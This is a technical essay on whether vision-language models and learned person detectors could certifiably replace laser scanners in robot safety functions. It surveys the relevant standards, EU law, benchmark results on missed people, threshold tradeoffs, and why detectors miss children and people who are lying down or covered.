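Under the 2011 robot standard, every safety function generally had to meet level d and category 3. The 2025 edition sets a level for each function in its Annex C. ISO's table of contents lists this annex as normative, which makes it binding, although IBF Solutions describes it as informative. Speed and separation monitoring protects people by stopping the robot or limiting its speed, and both functions default to level d. A designer who wants to replace a scanner should therefore plan for level d. According to IBF Solutions, departing from a default requires a more comprehensive risk assessment and more documentation.

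The new edition no longer requires category 3. A robot's safety function can also qualify with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, whatever its structure. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by an Analog Devices engineer who sat on the ISO committee, explains this limit, which the committee debated for years. A single self-testing channel can just meet it if its mean time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and its tests catch 90% of dangerous failures. The engineer expects the change to make room for new technology, such as cameras that measure depth by timing light. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* asks whether single-channel safety systems will now come to robotics.

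A single camera could in principle benefit from this too. But the threshold limits how often equipment breaks, so a camera and computer with reliable parts could meet it while running a model that often overlooks people.

The standard also relaxes the rules for very weak robots, which need only level b. According to Ferraro and colleagues, these robots can have no more than 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and a top speed of 250 millimetres a second. This exception doesn't help here, because a robot that can never exceed the reduced-speed limit can't use an absence judgment to move faster.

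Another new requirement would affect a model more than a scanner. Hartmann and colleagues report that integrators must protect the settings of safety functions against unauthorised changes and verify them with checksums. A scanner's settings are mainly the outlines of its fields, whereas a model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A checksum can show that those numbers are unchanged, but not that they work. If the model runs on a supplier's server and the supplier replaces it, the integrator no longer has the system that passed the assessment.

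### Failing without a fault

Performance levels were originally developed for random hardware failures, such as a laser diode burning out or a relay sticking. Nobody can predict when such a failure will happen, but the manufacturer can estimate how often it will. A second channel helps because two working parts rarely fail in the same hour.

A model that misses a crouching worker will probably miss the next worker who crouches in the same place, even though the model hasn't broken. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The committee member writing in ELE Times considers systematic failures more worrying than random hardware failures in any complex technology, and this was one of the objections to the old category 3 rule.

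Duplication protects much less against systematic failures. Suppose one camera with one model misses 1 person in 1,000. If two such systems failed independently, they would both miss only 1 person in a million. Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of failures in redundant hardware have a common cause, which would raise that to about 1 in 10,000. Two copies of the same model, given nearly the same picture, could stay close to 1 in 1,000. A second channel of a different kind, such as a depth sensor, would help far more than another copy of the model.

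Scanners have systematic weaknesses too, but manufacturers can state them and test for them. A test engineer puts a dark cylinder of the specified width into the field and checks that the outputs switch off. No single test object can represent every person a learned detector has to recognize. Its test set has to include people of every size, posture and clothing behind every kind of obstacle, and whoever assembles it has to think of the cases that matter.

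The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm caused by a system that has no fault but does not perform well enough. Under it, developers search for the situations that trigger such errors, reduce the known ones, and argue that the unknown ones are rare. A learned detector for robots would need a similar argument as well as a performance level.

### Where the scanner cannot look, and the reset button

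A scanner checks only a thin slice of the room. Someone standing on a platform may be above it, and someone lying on the floor may be below it. According to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which the robot standard still cites, people can get under the scanning plane undetected if it is more than 300 millimetres above the floor, or 200 millimetres where children may be present. A scanner can also miss someone standing behind an object that blocks its beams, or between the protective field and the robot if the field does not extend to the robot.

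The usual industrial remedy is to keep the robot stopped after a person crosses the field, even once the beams are clear again, until somebody resets it. A worker goes to a reset button outside the cell, checks that nobody is inside and presses it. ISO 13849-1 calls for the button to be where the worker can see the danger zone well, and pressing it only permits a separate start command. If machinery blocks the view, the designer can add a second button deep inside the cell. The worker then has to walk in, look around, press that button, leave, and press the outer one within a set time.

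ISO 10218-2:2025 has clauses on keeping people from getting trapped in the safeguarded space and on unexpected restarts. The European edition ties these clauses to EU legal requirements on starting machinery and trapping. Ding and colleagues follow the same principle in their test cell. After any stop, the operator has to clear the opening and acknowledge the stop on a control panel before the robot moves again.

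So factories already rely on a worker to look into the cell and judge that no one is there. Nobody assigns the worker a performance level, and tired workers surely press the button without looking. But the worker can walk around the pallet, call out, and remember that a colleague went in a minute ago. A model that raises the robot's speed automatically would have to do both the scanner's job and the worker's, usually from one fixed viewpoint.

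A model could add a check at the reset button. The controller can refuse the reset if the model detects a person in the cell, but the worker still has to look if it detects nobody. A miss then leaves the worker no less protected than before, as long as people don't stop checking because they rely on the model.

### What the standards and the law allow

The main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the three uses that TR 5469 covers. AI can work inside a safety function, as when a model replaces a robot's scanner. A conventional safety function can protect people from a machine that AI controls, as when a scanner stops a robot that runs on a learned model. AI can also help engineers design a safety function, as when Bajrami and colleagues used camera data to recommend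 new protective fields in factory cells.

The report neither forbids nor approves the use of AI in a safety function. Its purpose is to help developers apply AI appropriately as part of safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The testing company Nemko points out that it is a technical report, which offers guidance but no mandatory requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't certify a detector to it.

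TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody has yet found a sufficient set of methods. A small detector with fixed weights, trained for one camera and one hall, could plausibly fall into class II. A general-purpose vision-language model that answers free-form questions very likely falls into class III at present.

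The requirements are to come in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. Part 1 covers AI within a safety-related function. According to DIN's summary of its scope, developers should use it together with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it would add to level d rather than replace it. Designers who start now have to work without a finished set, because Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS.

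IEC TS 62998-1, published in 2019, covers sensors that protect people but don't fit an existing product standard, including systems that combine several such sensors. It addresses how dependably a sensor detects people under the conditions of use, including weather and light, as well as how often its parts fail. Dependable detection is the right thing to assess in a learned detector. SICK's outdoor scanner meets the specification, but it works by measuring distances. The specification is much less help in proving that a neural network will recognise people who weren't in its training data.

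The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, permits learned safety functions but requires outside assessment. Manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, when they assess the conformity of safety components whose behaviour evolves wholly or partly by itself through machine learning, or of machines with such systems built in. They may not assess these products alone, even if they follow a harmonised standard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space, and manufacturers must make it possible to record the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

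The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but one that the manufacturer freezes before delivery arguably does not. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered any software that performs a safety function, including AI. The final wording is narrower, which favours excluding frozen models.

The difference may hardly matter for a detector sold as a separate product. Devices for detecting people are on a second list in the regulation, and their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards fully cover the device. No such standards seem to exist for learned detectors. The wording matters most to an integrator who builds a frozen model into a robot cell and wants to assess it without outside help. It is also unclear how well the robot standard, ISO 10218, fits the new law, and the committee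 member in ELE Times wonders whether it already needs an update.

A model that mutes a certified scanner needs the same performance level as the scanner. Muting is the temporary, automatic suspension of a safety function, for example to let a pallet on a conveyor pass through a light curtain. A designer could have a model mute the scanner whenever the object in its field is only a cart, but ISO 13849-1 does not allow muting to reduce the safety of the function it suspends.

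### The case for certification, and the sceptics' case

Supporters of learned detection can point out that a scanner's guarantee is modest. The scanner misses people above and below its plane, and the standards accept this because designers know the limits and work around them. A manufacturer could similarly limit a learned detector to one type of camera at a set height, constant lighting, a marked floor, and trained adults in high-visibility vests. The manufacturer would freeze the weights, test the detector on many recorded people under exactly those conditions, and have the system slow the robot whenever the conditions no longer held. A depth sensor could check separately that the floor is where it should be. The model would then only have to classify objects that rise above the floor, and the robot would slow for anything the model could not identify.

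The rules are also moving in this direction. The robot standard now allows more than one architecture, TR 5469 treats AI as legitimate in a safety function, and EU law has a procedure for assessing it.

Sceptics would answer that an engineer can draw a scanner's blind spots on a floor plan but not a model's, because a model may give different answers for two pictures that look the same to a person. A list of permitted conditions helps only if the system can detect when they no longer hold, and that may take another learned judgment. The proposal for the new specification, published by BSI, the British standards body, favours using the technology but states that existing functional-safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, and that this makes adoption difficult.

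The robot in Ding and colleagues' Siemens cell carries a lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, that stops it in front of obstacles. This is a far simpler task than judging whether a whole room is empty, yet they left the function out of their safety argument because they had not established its performance level, its diagnostic coverage or its independence from the rest of the system. Bajrami and colleagues chose a straight-line relation between distance and speed partly because the safety assessor could follow it during acceptance testing. An assessor who wants to be able to follow the calculation will object to a detector with a billion weights.

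The sceptics' case is convincing for a general-purpose vision-language model, particularly one that runs on someone else's server and changes without notice. It is weaker for a small, frozen detector that works alongside a depth sensor in a hall specified by the detector's manufacturer. Such a detector could probably pass an assessment eventually, but the assessor would mostly be approving the geometry and the restrictions, and users would lose the convenience of asking any model about any room.

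### Homes and humanoids

The factory rules don't apply to household robots, which fall under ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch and carry objects.

The 2014 edition mainly covers harm to people, but extends to domestic animals and property where appropriate. EU machinery law uses much the same qualification. "Where appropriate" gives manufacturers a lot of discretion, but a household robot that checks only for people before speeding up is hard to reconcile with either text. A scanner helps here because it stops for a cat as readily as for a child, provided its scanning plane is low enough. Most cats would walk under the plane NIST used in its testbed, which was 0.4 metres high.

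Humanoid robots are also harder to stop safely. For an ordinary machine, the safe response to a fault is to cut the power, but a walking humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The safe state for such a robot is standing still and balanced, so its control program has to keep working during the emergency.

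Ding and colleagues ran their test with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. Conveyors enclosed most of the cell, and a certified light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams, a safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link designed for safety signals. If the link failed, the robot was meant to stand still. With components of this class, detection and evaluation can reach Performance Level e. The certifiable part ends where the command reaches the robot, because the onboard computer has no safety rating and nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing program. Other researchers have trained a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely, but Ding and colleagues note that its output is a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

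ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed yet. Research may be slow to fill this gap, because Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while standardisation received less attention.

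Even a perfect detector would leave a humanoid's safety function incomplete. A humanoid allowed to walk faster must also be able to slow down mid-stride when somebody opens the door, and no standard yet sets out how to certify that.

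## How a vision-language model judges that a room is empty

A vision-language model gets from a camera picture to the answer "no one is here" in four steps. Software shrinks the picture and cuts it into small squares. An image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. A language model processes those numbers together with the words of the question and then produces an answer. Information about a person who is small in the picture or half hidden can be lost at any step, and the resulting "no one is here" looks the same as a correct one.

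### Shrinking the picture

Online services limit how much of a picture reaches the model. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out the limits for seven models and checked them against the token counts each service reported. A token is a small unit that a model processes, and in a picture it is usually a square patch 28 or 32 pixels wide.

Suppose a 12-megapixel camera with a 90-degree view looks down a warehouse. Fifteen metres away, the picture covers a strip 30 metres wide. A worker is crouching there behind a pallet, and only the top of the head shows, about 20 centimetres across. With the limits that Vohra and Xu found, this is roughly what reaches each model:

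| Model | Picture after shrinking | Strip of warehouse per patch | Width of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 pixels | 38 cm | 15 pixels |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | about 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | 79 cm | 15 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol (default) | 4000 × 3000 pixels | 24 cm | 27 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol ("high" setting) | 1824 × 1368 pixels | 53 cm | 12 pixels |
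| Qwen3.8-27B | 4000 × 3008 pixels | 24 cm | 27 pixels |

For Claude, the head is about half as wide as a patch, and the rest of that patch shows the pallet and the wall. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had 12 models search for small objects, many of them symbols on architectural drawings. The size at which a model found half the targets ranged from less than 0.3 to 1.28 patches per side, and they recommend at least 1.5. By that rule, the crouching worker would have to be within about 5 metres of the camera for Claude. A head is a more familiar shape than a symbol on a floor plan, so the real limit is probably farther than that. A standing worker at 15 metres is more than four patches tall and much easier to find.

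Clutter makes a target harder to find, even when the target stays the same size. When Shi and colleagues put eight pieces of a drawing into one request without shrinking them, GPT-5.6 found 47% of the symbols instead of 77%. A model is probably also more likely to miss a person among full warehouse shelves than in an empty corridor.

The obvious remedy is to cut the picture into overlapping tiles and send them at full size. On 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, using up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 percentage points. The tiles should overlap by at least the width of a person, or someone may not appear whole in any tile. Tiling also takes more time and causes more false alarms. If the software asks about nine tiles separately and each answer has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the robot slows down needlessly about 9% of the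 time.

Vohra and Xu offered the models the extra answer that the picture doesn't show enough detail to tell. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but wrongly from the whole photograph, most likely because shrinking the photograph had removed the detail. Claude and Gemini both chose the extra answer about half the time. Otherwise, Claude usually stated low confidence, and only 5 to 9% of its answers were both wrong and confident, compared with 43 to 48% for Gemini. A prompt for absence judgments should therefore include a "cannot tell" option, and the controller should treat that answer as if a person were present, but for some models this option catches only about half of these errors.

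A picture can also fail to reach the model. OpenAI's default setting rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches, such as a 7680 by 4320 pixel photograph, and returns an error message. The controller has to treat that error as a missing report, as it would a lost connection.

### From patches to words

The encoder describes each patch partly by its surroundings, so a model can recognise a sleeve as part of an arm. This works less well when little of the body shows. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects* that in crowded scenes the encoder describes small or partly hidden objects less well, so the model locates them less accurately.

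A model can also encode the evidence and still give the wrong answer. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from photographs of everyday objects and asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported it missing in only 40 to 70% of the 452 edited pictures, compared with 98% for human annotators. A simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, told edited and original pictures apart better than the model's own answers did, scoring 0.89 to 0.94 against 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier may have picked up traces of the editing rather than the missing part. But if a model can also encode evidence of a person and still answer that the room is empty, a sharper camera would not prevent every miss.

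If a model reports a person who has already left the room, that is a false alarm. Missing a person who is still there is more dangerous, and Luo and colleagues also measured this type of error. On the unedited photographs, the models reported a visible part as absent in 0.2 to 5.8% of cases, depending on the model, even though the researchers had chosen those photographs because the part was easy to see.

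### How a conventional detector differs

A conventional person detector outputs boxes rather than answers to questions. Each box marks a place where the detector finds a person and has a score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and, if none remain, treats the room as empty.

The detector has some practical advantages. The engineer can see its threshold and lower it, and can use the box's position to calculate a distance. Detectors also handle small objects better than general models do, at least older ones. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) compares the detector YOLOv8m with Gemini Flash 2.5 and GPT-4, and reports that for objects under 32 pixels, accuracy was 76% for the detector and 42% and 44% for the two general models. For objects over 96 pixels, the gap was much smaller, at 96% against 83% and 85%. Newer vision-language models have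 probably narrowed the gap.

A detector still misses people. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) puts the share of people that YOLO11s finds in well-lit rooms at more than 90%, with a threshold of 0.5. That is good enough for watching a shop, where a person appears in hundreds of frames, but it allows up to one miss in ten.

Many systems combine a person detector with a vision-language model. In *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026), which looks for workplace safety violations, a small detector checks one frame a second and passes only the frames with people to the language model. This saves computing time, but it is the wrong design for judging that a room is empty, because the language model cannot correct the detector when it wrongly finds nobody. A robot should speed up only if both models find nobody.

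Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) used a check of this kind in *NOBODY Was There* to select training photographs without people. They accepted a photograph only if the original human labels, a detector and a vision-language model all indicated that it showed no one. They also asked the model about parts of a person, which is sensible when the check is for a robot too.

Agreement between an object detector and a vision-language model is weaker evidence if one can influence the other. When Luo and colleagues added a text stating that an object detector had not found the missing part, all nine models became more likely to report it as absent. The text was true in their test, but if a detector has overlooked a crouching worker, the same kind of text could change the vision-language model's answer from correct to wrong. It is safer to keep the detector's result out of the prompt and let the controller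 combine the two systems' results.

### Three claims in "the room is empty"

The sentence "the room is empty" combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What could establish it | What a single picture offers |
|---|---|---|
| No person is visible in the image | A reliable search of the picture | Direct but fallible evidence |
| The image covers the room | A floor plan and a check of the camera's position | Nothing about the space outside the frame |
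| Nothing in the room could hide a person | More viewpoints, a depth sensor or a search on foot | A view of possible hiding places, but not of what is behind them |

A camera image gives the model evidence that no person is visible, but not that the room is empty. The image does not show whether the room continues past the left edge of the frame. If someone knocks the camera so that it points at a wall, "no person is visible" will stay true while the robot works in a part of the room that the camera does not cover.

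People use what they can see around a hidden area to infer what is in it. *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) tests whether models can do the same by covering part of a photograph with a black rectangle and asking whether it hides a given object. Averaged over the covered-object and background-only cases, people got 99.4% right and the best model, GPT-5.6-Terra, got 94.3%. Models more often reported an object where there was only background than missed one that was there. That is the safer error for this use, but the test works only because the visible surroundings indicate whether the object is there.

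Other cases offer fewer clues. *SpatiaLab* (2026) includes questions about what lies under a blanket, which a model can answer only from indirect signs such as a bulge. In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 855 cases to test whether models can work out where an object outside the visible part of a scene must be. They describe this ability as unstable in current models. A worker who sits down behind a full pallet may leave no clue at all, in which case no improvement to the model would let it detect them.

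A model could still help with hiding places by listing every object in the picture large enough to conceal a person. The controller could then keep the robot at the lower speed until another sensor has checked behind each one. This asks the model about things that are visible in the picture, although it may miss some.

Engineers can determine what the camera covers when they install it, then check regularly that it hasn't moved. But hiding places change with every delivery. In a bare robot cell with two cameras facing each other, all three claims might hold. In a warehouse aisle or a child's bedroom, the claim that there are no hiding places will usually be false, even when no one is there.

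### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

Every system that decides whether a person is present has a threshold, even if nobody set one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas of signal detection theory, which separate how well a system can tell two situations apart from how readily it reports one of them:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

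The hit rate is the share of occupied pictures in which the system reports a person, so the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2). A higher criterion means the system needs more evidence before it reports a person. The theory's term for a higher criterion is "conservative", which is misleading here because a higher criterion makes the robot more dangerous.

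For example, take a system with a sensitivity of 4, which is good but not exceptional:

| Criterion | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.78 higher | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.78 lower | 0.3% | 11% |
| Set for one miss in 10,000 pictures | 0.01% | 39% |

In the last row, the misses almost disappear, but the robot slows down for two in five pictures of an empty room. Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better model or a better view.

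The shift of 0.78 is the average effect that *Represented but misread* (2026) reports for changing the order of the answer options, in models that judged texts rather than pictures. Stating how common each answer was shifted the criterion by another 0.42 on average, and sensitivity barely changed in either case. After additional training, some models reacted to the stated frequency more strongly than it justified. An operator who writes "this hall is normally empty at night" into the prompt may therefore raise the miss rate without changing the camera or the model.

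Reordering the options may matter less for pictures. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on short clips of a robot near a person, changing which letter stood for which answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points on one task, within the margin of error, and stayed the same on the other. Even so, a change of wording should count as a change to the safety function and require a new test of the miss rate.

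The question should also be phrased so that "yes" slows the robot. Models are often biased towards answering "yes", which causes false alarms if the question is "Is anyone there?" but missed people if it is "Is the room empty?" The wording should avoid negations too, such as "Confirm that there are no people who are not wearing a vest", because models can mishandle them. In *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), models marked the main subject of a description even when a "not" in it meant that nothing in the picture matched. *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) reports that typical encodings of text and images separate negated from ordinary statements hardly better than chance.

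### What the model expects to see

The surroundings also affect whether a model reports an object as present. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models about objects that were present but unlikely in their surroundings, and about missing objects that the surroundings suggested. In a picture of an office with a large train in it, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but not the train. It also reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. In a pilot test with 50 questions, four models scored between 96 and 100 on ordinary questions and about 60 on unexpected ones about the same pictures.

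The full test had 1,000 questions about objects that were present and 1,000 about objects that were absent. GPT-5's scores imply that it missed about 30% of the present objects and wrongly reported about 14% of the absent ones. Li and colleagues chose the questions to be hard, and newer models presumably do better. But the pattern is bad for judging absence, because the person a robot most needs to detect is often somewhere a person shouldn't be, such as on the floor behind a machine after closing time.

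A scene that suggests people can lead a model to mention someone who isn't there. Madinei and colleagues had 22 open models describe pictures with no people in them. The models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions, compared with 12.5% for human writers, and did so most often when the scene contained tableware, tools or other things that people use. The prompt asked them to guess what might be happening, so many of these captions describe a person implied by the scene rather than one the model mistakenly detected. Still, a robot relying on such a model might slow down more often for a laid table with nobody there than for a person lying on a bare floor.

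Efforts to stop models from reporting things that aren't there can make the models miss more of what is there. The method in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sometimes rejects objects that are in the picture. Madinei and colleagues had more success with extra training, which cut mentions of absent people by more than three quarters, while mentions of visible people fell by only 1.2 percentage points. That is a very good tradeoff for captions, but even a 1.2-point drop could be too much for a safety function.

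A test on empty rooms cannot reveal this problem. In *CrowdCue* (2026), a vision-language model trained to count crowds gave the correct answer, zero, for 33 of 35 pictures without people. Two older crowd-counting programs were right on only three and four. The model is clearly better at recognising an empty scene, but a program that always printed "zero" would have scored 35 out of 35. In ORIC, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision behaved much like such a program and never answered "yes". Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive training against identifying people.

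### Tests with people near the robot

Robotics researchers have mostly tested whether models can judge how dangerous a situation is, which is harder than judging whether anyone is there. For TouchSafeBench, Wang and colleagues simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot shares a home with a person and either follows them or rearranges objects alongside them. They took 450 short clips from these episodes for each of two tasks. In the first, the model had to judge whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it had to warn of an imminent collision.

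The study tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version of Gemini trained for robotics. The score combines the share of cases of each kind that a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. The best model scores were 56% for the current state and 51% for the warning, while a human expert with all camera views reached 74% and 75%. Adding depth images did not reliably help. In clips where the person came close without any contact, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm 74% of the time and the expert 22%.

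TouchSafeBench doesn't measure absence judgments, because a person is present in every episode, but it shows why a controller can't simply rely on the model's estimate of how far away a person is. In a smaller test with real recordings, GPT-5.5 had to judge whether a robot was within a metre of a person, and it was right in 52% of 50 clips, about the rate expected from guessing. Its conclusions almost always followed from its distance estimates, but those estimates were nearly unrelated to the true distances. In 6 of the 20 frames where the true distance was more than 2 metres, the model estimated less than 1 metre.

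Asking GPT-5.5 about the same clips more than once didn't help either. Two runs disagreed about one time in ten, but the majority of three answers was no more accurate than a single answer because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, tested three small open models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,243 real pictures from a robot's own camera. They sorted the pictures by hand into four levels of danger according to how close the nearest person was. Overall, the models did about as well as random guessing. Of the 222 pictures with somebody dangerously close, InternVL rated 2.6% as high danger, SmolVLM 1.6% and Qwen 40%. When a model got one of these pictures wrong, it didn't necessarily judge that no one was present, since it may have detected the person and underrated the danger.

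Detailed step-by-step instructions and some additional training raised Qwen's figure to 79%, but most of its high-danger warnings were then wrong. The increase looks more like the result of a lower threshold for warning than of better perception. Rudas and Kuzmenko also asked the models to draw a box around the person. Qwen's boxes were only slightly more accurate when it recognised the danger than when it missed it, with average overlaps of 0.49 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the model based it on the person. Larger models may well behave differently, but Rudas and Kuzmenko leave testing them to future work.

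*Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs* (Veeramani, Kisil and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that carries samples between instruments in a shared laboratory at the University of Liverpool. A conventional detector first looks for people and equipment, and a depth camera measures how far away they are. A vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, runs only if the detector finds a person, and judges whether that person is blocking the robot's path or using the equipment.

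The researchers collected 3,270 sets of pictures and depth data, with themselves as the people in them. The table shows how often the second stage judged both points correctly:

| Scenario | Original model | After training on the lab's pictures | With measured distances added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocks access to the equipment | 29% | 88% | 70% |
| Person blocks the path | 20% | 94% | 94% |
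| Several people | 43% | 90% | 82% |

Training on the robot's own surroundings helped a great deal. Adding correct distances to the prompt made two of the three results worse because the model misread them or relied on them too much. A controller that already has a measured distance should therefore use it directly, as a scanner system does.

These percentages describe what the system concludes about people in the scene, not how often it detects them. Veeramani and colleagues don't report how often the first stage misses someone, and if it misses someone, the second stage never runs. Their robot's existing laser-based obstacle detection makes it wait when a person is in the way, and the new system is meant to shorten that wait.

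### Why agreement with a laser does not count misses

In *Managing safety of the human on the factory floor*, Humphries, Van de Ven and colleagues (2024) compared distances measured by a camera system with those measured by a laser. They found an R² of 0.999983 and an average difference of 0.06 millimetres, and concluded that computer vision can replace lasers.

R² is the share of the variation in one set of measurements that the other set accounts for. To calculate it, a researcher needs pairs of distances, one from the camera and one from the laser, for the same person at the same moment. If the camera system misses the person, it produces no distance, so there is no pair. Suppose somebody approaches the robot 1,000 times and the camera system misses them 50 times. The remaining 950 pairs can agree to within a few millimetres and give an R² of 0.99998, even though the miss rate is 5%.

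R² also depends on how widely the distances vary. If their standard deviation is one metre, an R² of 0.999983 corresponds to a typical scatter of about 4 millimetres. The same scatter over a narrower range of distances would give a lower R², even though the camera was just as accurate. The average difference can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Humphries and colleagues therefore also checked the spread of the individual differences and found 95% of them within the limits they had set.

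All three figures concern the error in the position of a person the camera has found. This error is the term Zd in the formula for the protective separation distance. If the figures hold up in daily use, the allowance for Zd can be very small. But no allowance in the formula covers a person who is missing from the data.

To measure how often the system misses people, researchers need a record of who was in the room that doesn't depend on the camera being tested. They could place people at known positions, standing, crouching and partly covered, and count the pictures in which the system reports nobody. The laser alone can't provide this record, because it misses anyone entirely above or below its scanning plane. If the laser and the camera both miss a person lying on the floor, comparing their results won't reveal the error.

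## Why children, pets and sleeping people are missed

Laser scanners and cameras both tend to miss people who are small, close to the floor, covered or motionless. A factory can keep most of these people out, but a home can't because they live there. Detectors miss a crawling toddler, a teenager asleep under a duvet and a dog on the rug for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

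### Children

At the same distance from the camera, a toddler 90 centimetres tall spans half as many pixels from head to foot as an adult 1.80 metres tall. In the image the detector receives, the toddler is therefore only as tall as an adult standing twice as far away.

Most comparisons of children and adults come from research on self-driving cars. According to Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), 82% of the detection methods studied missed children more often than adults, including the 24 best. Brandao suggests several reasons besides size. Training pictures contain few children, partly because many are at school during working hours. Children also run, play and bend down to pick things up, so their postures vary more.

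Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight newer detectors on four collections of street pictures in which they had labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

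The ratio of child to adult miss rates is worst for the best detectors. Faster R-CNN missed one adult in 19 but one child in four. The comparison included 19,524 adults and only 591 children, so an overall miss rate comes almost entirely from adults and is a poor guide to how well a detector protects children. The pictures were also fairly easy, because Li and colleagues used only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. At night the average miss rates rose to 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children, although the second figure is based on only about 70 children. Newer detectors probably miss fewer people of any age, so the gap between adults and children is more informative today than the rates themselves.

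A closer camera would close the gap if detectors miss children because they look small in the picture, but if the cause is training mostly on adults, the detectors need more pictures of children. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to take up small areas of the picture, which suggests that size matters but doesn't rule out appearance. *Automatic infant 2D pose estimation from videos* (2024) provides some evidence for appearance. ViTPose, a model that locates people's joints and was trained mostly on pictures of adults, scored about 40 points lower on one set of infant pictures than on the usual adult ones. That score measures how accurately the model places joints, so it may still have detected a person.

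Training a detector on pictures of children helps, but it still misses some. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage*, trained a small detector on daycare pictures and tested it on 3,755 children in 564 other pictures from the same collection. It found 92.5% of them. Pasting extra, partly hidden children into the training pictures and adding noise and poor light raised this to 93.4%. Cutting each picture into overlapping tiles, which should help with small children, left it at 93.3%. The final version still missed about 250 children, even though all the pictures came from one camera and the test pictures looked much like the training pictures.

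The detector's miss rate for one child becomes the error rate of the absence judgment only when the child is alone, and then no adult is there to pull the child away from the robot. In a full playroom, the detector can miss one child and still judge correctly that someone is present, because it finds the others. The average test picture in Tran and colleagues' study showed almost seven children. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of children and adults for vision-language models that judge whether a room is empty.

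### People who are lying down or covered

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using labels that recorded which of 17 points on the body were visible. The average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was hidden, and 4.7 points higher when an eye, an ear or the nose was hidden. A desk, a duvet or a row of boxes usually leaves the head visible but hides the lower body, which these detectors rely on most.

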